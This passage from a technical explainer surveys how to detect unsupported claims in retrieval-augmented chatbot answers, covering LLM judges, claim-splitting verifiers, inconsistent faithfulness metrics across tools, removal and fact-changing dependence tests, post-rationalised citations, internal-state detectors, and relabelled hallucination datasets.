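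The column for single claims doesn't show the compute needed to split the summaries into claims. Tamber and colleagues split every summary with Llama 3.3, which has 70 billion parameters. A verifier with 110 million parameters takes very little compute to run, but the complete procedure takes far more if a model hundreds of times larger has to prepare the verifier's input.

None of these figures is high. The LLM judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would probably do better. The verifiers can do worse on text that differs from their training data.

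### Giving the judge labelled examples

One way to improve a judge is to show it how people labelled similar answers. FaithJudge, a method from Tamber and colleagues, does this with answers generated from the same source as the answer being judged.

FaithBench, Bao and colleagues' collection of difficult summaries, has ten summaries of each article, each written by a different model. To assess one summary, FaithJudge gives the judge the article and the other nine summaries, with human annotations of those nine. Each annotation gives the words that an annotator objected to, the related part of the article and a label of unwanted, questionable or benign. The judge then decides whether the tenth summary is consistent with the article.

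This shows the judge where models tend to go wrong on this article and how strict the annotators were. If HR staff had marked "two and a half days" as unsupported in nine earlier answers about unused leave, a judge given those labels could easily reject (c) in the tenth.

With o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 summaries that had an unwanted hallucination and passed 176 of the 203 consistent ones. Its balanced accuracy was therefore

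$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{322}{396} + \frac{176}{203}\right) \approx \frac{0.813 + 0.867}{2} = 0.840$$

Without examples (zero-shot judging), the same model reached 68.8% at best. More examples mainly helped the judge find more hallucinations, but slightly increased false alarms. It still missed 74 of the 396 hallucinations.

That 15-point gain was on FaithBench's difficult summaries. On RAGTruth's question-answering examples, which are closer to what a chatbot does, balanced accuracy rose from 81.6% to 85.4%.

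FaithJudge needs human labels for other answers to the same source, so it can't judge a live answer to a new question. It is better suited to a fixed set of test questions. An operator could have people label several answers to each question once, keep the retrieved passages the same, and use those labels to judge every later version of the chatbot.

### RT4CHART step by step

RT4CHART, the system by Yu and colleagues, also splits the answer into claims, but it checks each claim first against pieces of the context and then against all of it. They reason that a judge may overlook a small contradiction when reading a long context all at once, and may miss evidence that is spread out when reading only pieces.

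The context in their free-trial example has four sentences:

- S0: only the free-trial plan qualifies for an extension.
- S1: only new users qualify, and they must verify their identity.
- S2: the trial lasts 14 days.
- S3: eligible users may have one extension of seven days.

The chatbot's answer contains five claims, listed in the rows of the table below. RT4CHART divides the context into overlapping chunks. Here, each chunk has two sentences and shares one with the next, which gives three chunks: S0–S1, S1–S2 and S2–S3. An LLM judge then labels every claim against every chunk.

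| Claim | S0, S1 | S1, S2 | S2, S3 | Merged | Full context |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | contradicted | contradicted | baseless | contradicted | contradicted |
| Verification is not required | contradicted | contradicted | baseless | contradicted | contradicted |
| The trial lasts 14 days | baseless | supported | supported | supported | supported |
| Verified new users can get one seven-day extension | baseless | baseless | baseless | baseless | supported |
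| The trial includes priority email support | baseless | baseless | baseless | baseless | baseless |

A fixed rule merges the labels in each row into one label for the claim. The claim is "contradicted" if any chunk contradicts it, "supported" if at least one chunk supports it and none contradicts it, and "baseless" if no chunk does either.

The claim about the seven-day extension fails this local check because it depends on S0, S1 and S3, and S3 is in a different chunk from the other two. Each chunk's "baseless" label is correct, but the merged label is wrong because the full context supports the claim. In the second pass, the judge reads all four sentences together and labels the claim as supported. The claim about email support stays baseless because no combination of sentences supports it.

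The second pass can also overturn a contradiction. For example, the leave policy might have a fourth passage, far from P2, that lets staff on parental leave keep carried-over days until June. A chunk with only P2 would seem to contradict the claim that these staff have until June, and the merging rule would choose that label over the others. With the full context, the judge can correct the label because the fourth passage is an exception to P2.

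In the second pass, the judge gets the full context for each claim. If the merged label is supported or contradicted, the judge also gets a pointer to the chunk that produced the label. If the merged label is baseless, there is no pointer, and the judge searches from the beginning. In either case, it must find the evidence in the full text again before it gives a final label.

The final labels of the claims determine the verdict on the whole answer. If any claim is contradicted, the answer is contradicted. If none is contradicted but at least one is baseless, the answer is baseless. An answer passes only if all its claims are supported. The free-trial answer is therefore contradicted, even though two of its five claims are supported.

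The default chunk is 25 sentences long, with an overlap of 10; the two-sentence chunks are only for illustration. With the default settings, sentences up to ten apart always share a chunk, and those 25 or more apart never do. Shortening chunks to 15 sentences with the same overlap caused more false alarms, reducing precision on one test set from 0.772 to 0.636.

With GPT-4o mini as the judge, RT4CHART had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718 on RAGTruth++, a re-annotated part of RAGTruth. On the same answers, Vectara's HHEM made no false alarms but found 26.9% of the unfaithful answers. LettuceDetect had a precision of 0.921 and found 23.3%.

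Most of this lead seems to come from the LLM judge rather than the elaborate procedure. Yu and colleagues also gave GPT-4o mini the whole context and the whole answer in a single prompt and asked it to mark the unsupported parts. This had a precision of 0.861, a recall of 0.630 and an F1 of 0.727, compared with an F1 of 0.776 for RT4CHART. The procedure helps much more with locating the errors. The F1 for overlap between the marked text and the human annotations was 0.404 for RT4CHART and 0.081 for the single prompt. Someone repairing a chatbot needs to know where the errors are, so the extra work can be worthwhile even if it adds little to the overall verdict.

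The second pass raised recall on RAGTruth++ from 0.655 to 0.718 with almost no loss of precision. On a larger re-annotated set, it found more bad answers but also raised more false alarms, and F1 didn't change. Replacing the judge with GLM-4.7, a stronger model, had a bigger effect. Recall on RAGTruth++ rose to 0.983 and precision fell to 0.808. On the larger set, precision fell from 0.781 to 0.663, so about a third of the flags were wrong. Yu and colleagues describe the performance as broadly stable across judges, which is fair for F1, but an operator who changed the judge would see a very different number of flags.

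With *n* claims and *K* chunks, RT4CHART makes *nK* local judgements and *n* global ones, a total of 20 for the free-trial answer. With GPT-4o mini, the average cost was still only about one cent per answer.

### One bad claim in a long answer

RT4CHART's rule for the whole answer is much stricter than the average that Es and colleagues use. Suppose a chatbot makes 20 claims about leave, and all are supported except (d), that the company pays out surplus days. The average is 19/20, or 0.95, which would pass almost any threshold. But the other 19 claims don't help an employee who gives up holiday because of (d). A rule that fails any answer containing an unsupported claim would fail this one.

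Padding an answer can also raise its average score. If the chatbot copies from P3 and adds to its four-part answer that part-time staff accrue leave in proportion to their hours, its score rises from 2/4 to 3/5, even though the addition is of no use to the employee.

The strict rule has the opposite problem, because it depends on the checker being right about every claim. If a checker wrongly rejects a share *e* of supported claims, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it fails a perfectly faithful answer with *n* claims is

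$$1 - (1 - e)^n$$

If each claim has an independent 2% chance of error, and the strict rule fails an answer for a single error, an answer with four claims has about an 8% chance of failing and one with 20 claims has about a 33% chance. Long answers fail more often even when they are just as faithful. An operator who uses the strict rule should compare answers of similar length, or at least check whether answers have become longer when the failure rate rises.

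Averaging scores over many answers also hides how the unsupported claims are distributed. *A Comparative Study of Language Models for Khmer Retrieval-Augmented Question Answering* (Ros, Pov and colleagues, 2026) applied the formula to five models on 200 questions about telecommunications documents and reported averages from 0.556 to 0.859. An average of 0.859 could mean that most answers contain one unsupported claim among seven, or that about one answer in seven has no supported claims and the rest are fully supported. Reporting the share of answers with at least one unsupported claim alongside the average would help distinguish these cases.

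The average score also depends on whether each answer or each claim gets equal weight. If one answer has only one claim, which is unsupported, and another has nine claims, all supported, averaging the two answers' scores gives 0.5. Pooling the claims gives 0.9, because nine of the ten are supported.

### Different quantities under one name

Ragas defines faithfulness as the number of claims in an answer that the retrieved context supports, divided by the total number of claims in the answer. In its example, the answer is that Einstein was born in Germany on 20 March 1879. The context describes him as German-born but gives the date as 14 March. It therefore supports the claim about his birthplace but not the one about the date, so the score is 0.5.

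Datadog's *Ragas Evaluations*, which documents a monitoring product that includes the same metric, describes the last step as dividing the number of contradicting statements by the total. Read literally, this makes 0 the best score, and baseless claims don't affect it.

DeepEval's *Faithfulness* divides "truthful" claims by all claims, a formula that resembles the Ragas one, but it counts a claim as truthful if it doesn't contradict the context. The `penalize_ambiguous_claims` setting, which is off by default, stops ambiguous claims from counting as faithful. According to the FAQ on the same page, however, a true claim that is missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful. Documentation from Confident AI, the company behind DeepEval, also describes the metric as counting claims that the context supports. An operator who reads either description could easily believe that the default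 score catches unsupported claims.

DeepEval also has a mode in which a separate model, Jev, judges the answer as a whole. Jev answers three questions: whether the context supports every claim, whether no claim contradicts the context, and how much of the answer is grounded. The question about support has a weight of 2 and the others have a weight of 1. If Jev were certain about the leave-policy answer, its replies would be worth about 0, 1 and 0.5:

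$$\frac{2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 + 1 \times 0.5}{4} = 0.375$$

An Amazon evaluation tool doesn't count claims either. The judge prompt in AWS's *Amazon Nova Pro* calls for one of five ratings, from 0 ("none is faithful") to 4 ("all is faithful"). The answer with 19 supported claims out of 20 would presumably get a 3 ("most is faithful"), and so would an answer with 15 out of 20.

Here is the four-part leave answer under each definition, if (c) counts as baseless:

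| Metric | What it measures | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ragas | Supported claims out of all claims | 0.5 |
| DeepEval, default | Claims without a contradiction out of all claims | 1.0 |
| DeepEval, Jev alone | Weighted mean of three judgements on the whole answer | 0.375 |
| Datadog | Contradicting claims out of all claims | 0 (lower is better) |
| AWS | Rating of the whole answer, from 0 to 4 | 2 |

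The chatbot tested by Bal and Puhan scored higher without retrieved abstracts (0.978) than with them because of the contradiction rule. They call the 0.978 score an artefact of the metric, yet they describe faithfulness in their method as a measure of whether the context supports every claim.

The same thing could happen in a running system if the search component breaks and returns nothing, or if it returns passages about something else. The answer then has less to contradict, so the score may rise just as the chatbot starts answering from memory.

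Bal and Puhan advise reading faithfulness together with answer relevancy, a score for how directly the answer addresses the question. This would have worked in their study, where relevancy fell from at least 0.658 with retrieval to 0.287 without it. But it won't always work, because an answer like claim (d) addresses the employee's question directly and contradicts nothing, so it would score well on both. A rule that requires support catches claim (d) without a second metric.

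Amazon also offers a check that can block an answer before the user sees it. AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses* defines any new information in an answer as ungrounded, so (d) should lower the score. Operators set a minimum score between 0 and 0.99, and the check blocks any answer that scores below it.

A setting determines how inferences are scored. The Classic tier lowers the score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases, while the Standard tier allows for reasoning. For example, "With eight unused days you can carry over only five" follows from P1 but isn't stated there, so the Classic tier would mark it down and the Standard tier might not. AWS warns that the same response can get different scores in the two tiers and advises operators to retest their thresholds after switching.

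An operator can also switch from Standard to Classic by accident, because Classic is the default and a settings update that doesn't name a tier resets the check to it. Grounding scores could then fall even though the chatbot hasn't changed.

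## Testing whether an answer depends on the documents

The scores described so far compare an answer with the retrieved passages, so a chatbot gets the same score for saying that carried-over days expire in March whether it took the date from P2 or from its training. To tell these cases apart, researchers measure dependence, which is how much the wording or probability of an answer changes when they change or remove the passages.

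### Support and dependence

A claim can have either property without the other, as the leave policy illustrates:

| | Depends on the passages | Doesn't depend on the passages |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported** | "You may carry over five days." The number comes from P1. | "Part-time staff accrue leave in proportion to their hours." P3 states this, but the rule is so common that a model might write it without P3. |
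| **Not supported** | (c) "A half-time employee can therefore carry over two and a half days." The number is half the limit in P1. | (d) "Any further unused days are paid out." The model is guessing from what other employers do. |

A supported claim that doesn't depend on the passages is harmless now but may become wrong when the document changes. Suppose the company rewrites P3 to give part-time staff the full allowance. A chatbot that was repeating the usual rule instead of using P3 will keep giving the old answer. A support check could catch the error at that point, but only if the operator runs one on live answers. A dependence test can expose the weakness before the policy changes.

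### Citations added after the fact

Wallat and colleagues apply the same distinction to citations. They call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement, and faithful only if the document also causally influenced it. Suppose a chatbot says that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a document that says so. It may have taken the answer from the document, or generated the answer from its training data and then searched for a document that agreed. Wallat and colleagues call the second case post-rationalisation. The reader sees the same sentence and citation in both cases.

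*Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (Saxena, Padia and colleagues, 2025) compares citing during writing with adding citations after drafting, and finds a trade-off between coverage and correctness. Post-rationalisation can occur even when the model cites as it writes.

Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer with citations. The model answered real users' questions from five Wikipedia passages. For each answer, the researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, appended it to a different document and asked the question again. One answer named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films. When the researchers added "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address, the model cited that passage too.

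The new answer contained the original phrase in 63–70% of cases, and the researchers discarded the rest. In the cases they kept, the model cited the altered document for the phrase 12% of the time when it was a random document, 57% when it was one the model had classed as relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else.

They also checked whether the altered documents really lacked the answer. The model produced the original statement in 14–21% of cases when given only the altered document, compared with roughly 30–40% when given documents it had originally cited. Most of the altered documents therefore seem to have lacked the claim, although the low rate even with the cited documents suggests that the model's answers were unstable in general.

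Wallat and colleagues say that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which overstates the result. The 57% is how often the model cited a deliberately altered document, and Command R+ cited about three documents per statement on average. In the Nixon example, it kept its two original citations and added a third, so the original two may have been faithful.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence, so an altered passage could be cited only if it replaced the original one. Four copied words moved the citation to a relevant but previously uncited passage in 14.0% of cases on the same set of questions, and in 2.9% on questions from RAGTruth.

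They also ran a control in which they planted nothing. In one variant, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and the new answer cited that passage at least once in 79–90% of cases. In the control, the figure was 100%, because they had selected passages that the answer already cited, so the 79–90% is not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. Wallat and colleagues counted only citations for the same statement, so this problem doesn't explain their 55%.

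Khan and Bhuyan ran the same test on three search agents that other researchers had trained from Qwen2.5-7B by rewarding correct final answers. Two had rates close to the original model's, and one was slightly worse. The study could have missed differences smaller than about seven percentage points, but it rules out a large improvement, so this training evidently did little to teach the agents to cite what they used.

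### Changing a fact in the passages

Planting words tests how a model chooses its citations, which may be separate from how it finds the answer. A model could read the answer in the right passage and then choose a citation by matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (Van Dort and Heuss, 2026) studied the internal mechanism behind citations in a model with eight billion parameters. According to *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), that study found that shallow heuristics produce the citations in parallel with the answer.

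Abbas and colleagues tested whether an answer came from the passages. They took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked the question again. The model had used the passages if it gave the new value, and had answered from memory if it repeated the old one.

Answers came from memory in 1.2% of cases for the smallest Qwen2.5 model tested and 13.3% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest rate, 15.7%. The rate also depends on how far the researchers moved the date. For the largest Qwen model, it was 8.5% when they moved the date by two to five years and 17.6% when they moved it by more than a century.

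Rejecting an absurd date isn't obviously a fault. In about a quarter of its records, the largest Qwen model reported the altered date but also gave the date it remembered and said the source seemed wrong. Abbas and colleagues count such answers as using the context, and a user would probably prefer them to either date alone.

For the four models with at least three billion parameters, 89–100% of the answers from memory had a citation, about the same as for answers from the passages. A citation was therefore almost no help in telling whether a sentence came from memory or from the passages.

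An entailment model did no better than chance at separating answers from memory from answers taken from the passages. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the answering model citing a passage that agrees with what it wrote from memory, but it seems more likely that the entailment model was bad at noticing one wrong date in a passage. Three other entailment models had the same trouble. The citation explanation makes sense for ordinary passages, where memory and document often agree, but it can't explain this result because the researchers had removed the old date from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 answers from memory cited a passage containing the date in the answer, so a competent support check should have rejected them all. Instead, they had a higher average entailment score (0.329) than the answers taken from the passages (0.214).

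### The removal test

Changing facts works only when an answer contains a suitable fact. On one set of questions that call for long explanations, 132 of 800 answers had one. A more general approach is to keep the answer fixed and remove the passages.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, applied this to individual sentences. Earlier researchers had mostly scored whole answers in this way. The procedure uses a language model as a scorer, which reads the finished answer and reports how probable each token was, given everything before it:

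1. The scorer reads the question, the passages and the answer.
2. It reads the question and the answer again without the passages.
3. For each sentence, software takes the difference in log-probability for every token and averages the differences.
4. It flags sentences whose average difference is below a threshold.

For a sentence of *n* tokens, $w_1$ to $w_n$, the average difference is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(w_i \mid C, a_i)}{P(w_i \mid a_i)}$$

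where *C* is the context and $a_i$ is the question together with the part of the answer before $w_i$. Each term is a difference in log-probability, written as the logarithm of a ratio. A large gap means that the passages made the sentence much easier to predict.

Here is an invented calculation for three claims about leave, each shortened to four tokens:

| Claim | Probabilities with passages | Probabilities without | Gap |
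|---|---|---|---|
| (b) They / expire / in / March | 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.87 |
| (c) Half-timers / carry / over / 2.5 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.9, 0.02 | 0.92 |
| (d) Extra / days / are / paid | 0.2, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.8, 0.25 | 0.12 |

For (b), the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\ln\frac{0.5}{0.5} + \ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + \ln\frac{0.9}{0.9} + \ln\frac{0.8}{0.1}\right) = \frac{0 + 1.39 + 0 + 2.08}{4} \approx 0.87$$

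With a threshold of 0.3, the test flags (d) and passes (b). It also passes (c), because the scorer would assign "2.5" a low probability without the five-day limit in its input.

Bouke tried the removal test with six scorers on RAGTruth. The test needs no training, and its AUC for ranking sentences was between 0.717 and 0.745. Perplexity, which measures how surprising a sentence is with the passages present, reached at most 0.666. The table compares the removal test, using its best scorer, with a trained verifier and an LLM judge. TofuEval contains meeting summaries, and RAGBench contains short answers to questions.

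| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal test | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| MiniCheck, best version | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

On RAGTruth, MiniCheck's best version was the one that read the full context.

Bouke attributes the poor result on RAGBench to answers that the scorer could produce from memory. For such answers, removing the passage makes little difference, even when the passage supports them. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment also truncated the text in 23.4% of the RAGBench cases, and the other detectors did worse there too.

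The removal test's main advantage is that it needs little compute. With the smallest scorer, it used about one forty-seventh of the LLM judge's compute, though its AUC fell from 0.745 to 0.717. The savings are smaller relative to full-context MiniCheck, which used only about 1.7 times as much compute as this version of the test and had an AUC of 0.831. MiniCheck is probably the better choice for operators who can run it on text similar to its training data. Adding the removal test's measurements did not clearly improve MiniCheck or the judge on RAGTruth, but it did improve weaker verifiers.

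The test works better on whole answers when it uses the lowest sentence gap rather than the average. With the best scorer, this raised the AUC for finding answers that contained an error from 0.736 to 0.814 on RAGTruth. Averaging hides one bad sentence among many good ones, just as averaging claim scores hides one bad claim. But the improvement wasn't statistically significant for the smaller scorers or on RAGBench.

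Removing one chunk at a time can also indicate where a sentence came from. The chunk whose removal lowers the sentence's probability most is a candidate source. Three annotators examined these candidates for 120 supported sentences and judged that 82.5% gave at least partial support and 58% gave full support. A reviewer could use the candidate chunk as a place to start reading, but not as a verified citation.

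### What removal misses

None of Bouke's scorers wrote the answers it scored. This makes the test practical, because an operator can use a small local scorer to check a chatbot that runs on another company's servers. But it also means that the gap describes the scorer rather than the chatbot. Suppose a large chatbot learned a drug's usual dose in training, a small scorer didn't, and a retrieved passage states the dose. The chatbot's sentence giving the dose will be much more predictable to the scorer with the passage than without it, so the test will count the sentence as dependent on the passage even if the chatbot never used the passage.

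Using the chatbot's own model as the scorer would only partly solve this. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods for detecting answers that came from a model's memory, scoring each answer with the model that had written it. Comparing probabilities with and without the passages worked best, with an average AUC of 0.79 at the disputed value and 0.67 to 0.70 over the whole sentence. They point out that this comparison measures whether the model knew the answer, not whether it used that knowledge. For example, a model may know a date and still take it from the passage.

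Bouke describes two ways the test can fail. It can miss an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the passages, because removing the passages can make that sentence less probable too. When passages are removed one at a time, the test can also make a supported sentence look independent of them. If two passages contain the same rule, removing either one barely changes the sentence's probability because the other remains. Removing all the passages at once avoids this second problem.

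The first failure is serious for unsupported inferences, because by definition they start from something in the context. Claim (c) takes its subject from P3 and its arithmetic from P1, so it depends heavily on passages that don't support it. Claim (d) depends on them much less. A removal test should therefore be better at catching claims that come from the model's memory than claims that go beyond what the passages support. Bouke's results don't show how large the difference is, because the baseless group combines unsupported inferences with outright fabrications. A classifier trained on several measurements had an AUC of 0.770 for that group and 0.777 for contradictions.

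A removal test does catch a broken search component that returns nothing. With no documents to remove, the scorer would receive the same text both times, so every gap would be zero and the test would flag every sentence. Such a failure can raise a score based only on contradictions, as it did for Bal and Puhan.

### Detectors that read internal states

Operators who run their own model can examine its calculations as it generates an answer. Most current language models process text in a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier text, including the retrieved passages, and a feed-forward step is thought to supply much of what the model learned in training. Both steps add their results to the model's internal state, a list of numbers updated at each layer. Researchers hope to use these contributions to tell whether an answer comes from the passages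 or from training.

Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, take four measurements at the moment a model writes the number in a citation:

- how closely the document text that the model attends to matches the internal state at the citation;
- how much attention goes to the first token of the input, which earlier research links to combining information across long texts;
- how large the feed-forward contribution is;
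- how far the attention and feed-forward contributions point in the same direction.

These signals come from inside the model, but a small classifier combines them to judge whether the cited document supports the claim.

The test cases were reports that two Llama models, with three and eight billion parameters, wrote from up to 15 documents, so the errors occurred naturally. A 70-billion-parameter Llama judge labelled the citations, and two people checked 100 of its labels. The best AUC was 0.737, for the larger model. At the chosen threshold, precision was 0.334 and recall was 0.688, so about two in three flags were false alarms.

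Correct citations had larger feed-forward contributions, which also doesn't fit the idea that bad citations come from the model relying too much on memory. Dassen and colleagues interpret this as the model's knowledge confirming the retrieved text. The two contributions agreed more for correct citations in the smaller model but less in the larger model's best detector, so an operator who changed models would probably have to retrain the detector.

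*LatentAudit* (Yu, Xing and Han, 2026) reports much better results. It averages the model's internal state over the most distinctive words of an answer and measures the distance from that average to a numerical representation of the passages, giving extra weight to differences that are unusual among a small set of calibration examples. It flags the answer if the distance is large. On medical questions with Llama 3 8B, the AUC was 0.942, close to the 0.948 of a GPT-4o judge. The check took 0.77 milliseconds, compared with about 5.3 seconds for the judge.

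However, its test cases were artificial. The researchers created unsupported cases by replacing the passages with contradictory ones. In a harder test, they also used passages from the wrong source or removed key evidence. A contradictory passage is easier to detect than one unsupported step in an otherwise faithful answer. On questions that require combining two documents, the AUC was about 0.99 for contradictions but only 0.82 to 0.86 when part of the evidence was missing.

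Those partial cases are the closest to unsupported inference. In one, the passage says only that researchers evaluated a therapy in 100 patients, and the answer says that the therapy reduces mortality. LatentAudit rejects the answer, which seems right, but the paper lists the rejection as a false positive. That label makes the figures for partial support harder to interpret.

Both methods need access to the model's internal states, and companies that offer a model only through an API generally don't provide it. Yu, Xing and Han suggest running a closed model's output through a smaller open model. The detector would then measure how the smaller model processes the answer, which is also a limitation of Bouke's scorers.

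### Why models leave the documents

Models often add unsupported material when the passages are relevant but incomplete. For example, P1 to P3 are all about leave, but none covers payment for surplus days, the subject of claim (d).

*Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a question about when the director of *Parasite* was born. One passage names the director as Bong Joon-ho, and another mentions an award the film won. Both are relevant, but neither gives his year of birth. The search always returns its best matches, so it gives no sign that the fact is missing.

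In one test, 12 open models received 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 with insufficient ones, with instructions to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. Depending on the model, they still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient passages. They also refused up to 29.7% of the questions with sufficient passages. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so current commercial models may do better, though size alone didn't reliably help. Qwen3-32B answered 48.7% of the questions with insufficient passages, compared with 40.7% for the smaller Qwen3-14B.

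Incomplete passages may even be worse than none. Chen, Hua and Xiao cite a 2025 study by Joren and colleagues in which wrong answers rose from 10.2% without context to 66.1% with insufficient context. A model that would otherwise decline to answer may answer because the text looks relevant.

An operator can check for gaps in the evidence before the chatbot writes anything. Chen, Hua and Xiao built RINSE, a small scorer that uses only the question and passages to estimate whether the evidence is sufficient. It took about 37 milliseconds per question and ranked sufficient evidence above insufficient evidence with a score of 0.837, where 0.5 is chance. When they used it to decide which questions to pass to the 12 models, the average share of insufficient cases that the models answered fell from 63.6% to 51.1%, but the share of answerable questions that they answered also fell, from 86.1% to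 78.3%. The first reduction is useful, but an operator whose searches usually succeed would lose answers to many questions that the documents could support.

Models may also ignore evidence they have. In *Facet-Level Tracing of Evidence Uncertainty and Hallucination in RAG*, Elchafei, Swain and colleagues (2026) tried to separate this from missing evidence. They split questions into sub-questions and had three models answer each one from the passages alone, from passages and memory together, and from memory alone. They classed evidence as "overridden" if the search found relevant passages and the passages-only answer failed, but an answer that could use memory succeeded. This happened for 28.4% of the medical sub-questions and 42.3% of the general-knowledge ones. They conclude that models ignore evidence far more often than retrieval fails.

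The researchers' own example suggests a different explanation, that the model used memory to fill a gap in the passages rather than to override an answer in them. The question is which Oklahoma player in the 1951 Sugar Bowl, an American football game, later won the Heisman Trophy. The search returned passages that closely matched the topic, but the model gave no answer in strict mode. With memory allowed, it correctly named Billy Vessels. The researchers classed both parts of the question as overridden, although they describe the evidence for one part as insufficient. Without that evidence, the strict-mode instruction required the model to refuse. Such gaps probably account for an unknown share of the 28.4% and 42.3%.

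In the same comparison, GPT-4o mini scored higher when it could use its memory. On general-knowledge questions that link two documents, the word overlap (F1) between its answers and the reference answers was 0.483 in strict mode and 0.655 in mixed mode. An operator who chose between prompts on this score alone would choose the one that lets the chatbot answer from memory.

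## Hallucination datasets and the errors human reviewers miss

To measure how well a hallucination detector works, researchers need answers whose errors are already labeled. People usually do the labeling by reading each answer against its source, and they miss many errors. Researchers who recheck these datasets typically find many more errors than the original labels show, so some of a detector's apparent false alarms were correct.

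### Making a dataset

Niu and colleagues built RAGTruth from news articles, Yelp records about restaurants and nightlife, and everyday questions with three retrieved passages each. They gave each of the 2,965 inputs to six models from 2023, which produced 17,790 answers.

Annotators with degrees in English, communications or a related subject were then paid $25 an hour to look for errors. Each annotator saw a source and its six answers on one page, marked the exact words that the source did not support (a span), and chose an error type. Two annotators labelled each answer independently, and a third reviewed the answers on which they differed considerably (adjudication).

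The first two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers and 78.8% of spans, which is good evidence that they applied the rules consistently. But two people can overlook the same error, and adjudication can't catch it because there is no disagreement to settle.

The labels also depend on conventions. Some fields in the Yelp records are empty, and models often took an empty field to mean that a restaurant lacked the feature. Niu and colleagues counted this as a baseless claim but tagged these cases for users who disagree. The convention probably helps explain why 68.6% of answers based on these records contain an error, compared with 29.1% for question answering. An operator will therefore learn more from a detector's score on the question-answering part than from its score on the whole collection.

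The sources in TRIVIA+, from Chen and colleagues, average 9,300 characters and reach 94,000, while the sources for RAGTruth's questions average 1,300. TRIVIA+ takes its questions from five existing datasets, and three models answered them.

Most answers from a good model are faithful, so annotators can spend a lot of time checking answers without finding errors. To avoid this, Chen and colleagues kept only questions on which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This raised the share of unfaithful answers to about 35%. They acknowledge that, as a result, the collection may contain too few subtle errors in answers that otherwise match the reference.

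For the first third of TRIVIA+, two annotators labelled each sentence, and up to four more joined if those two disagreed. Chen and colleagues then dropped the least reliable annotators, and three of the others labelled each remaining answer. An answer counts as unfaithful if a majority rejects any of its sentences.

FACTS Grounding, a leaderboard that ranks models by how closely their answers stick to a long document, does not publish those answers. Chen and colleagues therefore couldn't test detectors on it, and outsiders can't recheck its verdicts.

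### Errors written to order

Researchers can save most of this labour by having a model write the errors. HaluEval contains 20,000 answers to questions, half of them wrong answers that GPT-3.5 was told to write. The labels are known in advance, but they can be wrong, because a model sometimes fails to write a wrong answer when told to, and the supposedly clean answers can contain unintended errors.

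Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model as a detector, separately on each of three datasets. They compared the resulting detectors with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used as an LLM judge without this fine-tuning.

| Collection | Errors | Trained detector, F1 | Trained detector, AUC | LLM judge, F1 | LLM judge, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Written to order | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.825 | 0.815 |
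| RAGTruth, questions | Natural | 0.671 | 0.871 | 0.617 | 0.825 |
| TRIVIA+ | Natural | 0.663 | 0.777 | 0.694 | 0.766 |

The F1 scores exaggerate the contrast because half of HaluEval's answers are wrong, compared with a smaller share in the other two collections. AUC doesn't depend on that share, and the trained detector's AUC still falls from 0.999 on HaluEval to 0.871 and 0.777 on the other two.

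The LLM judge had almost the same AUC on HaluEval as on RAGTruth, so HaluEval's deliberate errors don't seem any easier to find by comparing an answer with its source. More likely, the trained detector learned to recognise how GPT-3.5 writes when told to be wrong. When Chen and colleagues plotted numerical representations of the answers, HaluEval's wrong answers were separate from its right ones, while natural errors were mixed in with faithful answers. A detector that relies on this difference would be little use on a chatbot that hasn't been told to make errors. The source of the test errors therefore matters when choosing a detector.

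### What rechecking found

The largest rise in labelled errors comes from RAGTruth++, for which two annotators independently rechecked 408 of RAGTruth's question-answering responses and news summaries. Yu and colleagues report that the number of labelled spans rose from 86 to 865.

Ten times as many spans does not necessarily mean ten times as many bad answers, because annotators can divide the same sentence into different numbers of spans. Suppose a chatbot says that "any further unused days are paid out in January at the full daily rate". One annotator might mark the whole sentence as one span, while another might mark "paid out", "in January" and "at the full daily rate" as three.

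Yu and colleagues don't give the rule that the RAGTruth++ annotators followed, so it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from each of missed errors, finer spans and a stricter definition. The 408 answers also started with unusually few labels, averaging 0.21 spans each compared with 0.43 for the same two tasks in RAGTruth as a whole, so rechecking the rest would probably bring a smaller rise.

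Yu and colleagues' own relabelling, RAGTruth-Enhance, covers 2,675 answers from all three tasks. They had an LLM judge every answer, and it disagreed with the original labels on 1,546. Two of the researchers independently reviewed each of those answers and settled nearly all their differences by discussion. The team left the other labels unchanged after checking 70 of them and finding more than 98% correct.

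The new labels include 1.68 times as many unfaithful answers and 3.1 times as many spans, so spans per unfaithful answer rose by about 85%. Much of the increase in spans comes from marking more pieces, or smaller ones, within each unfaithful answer.

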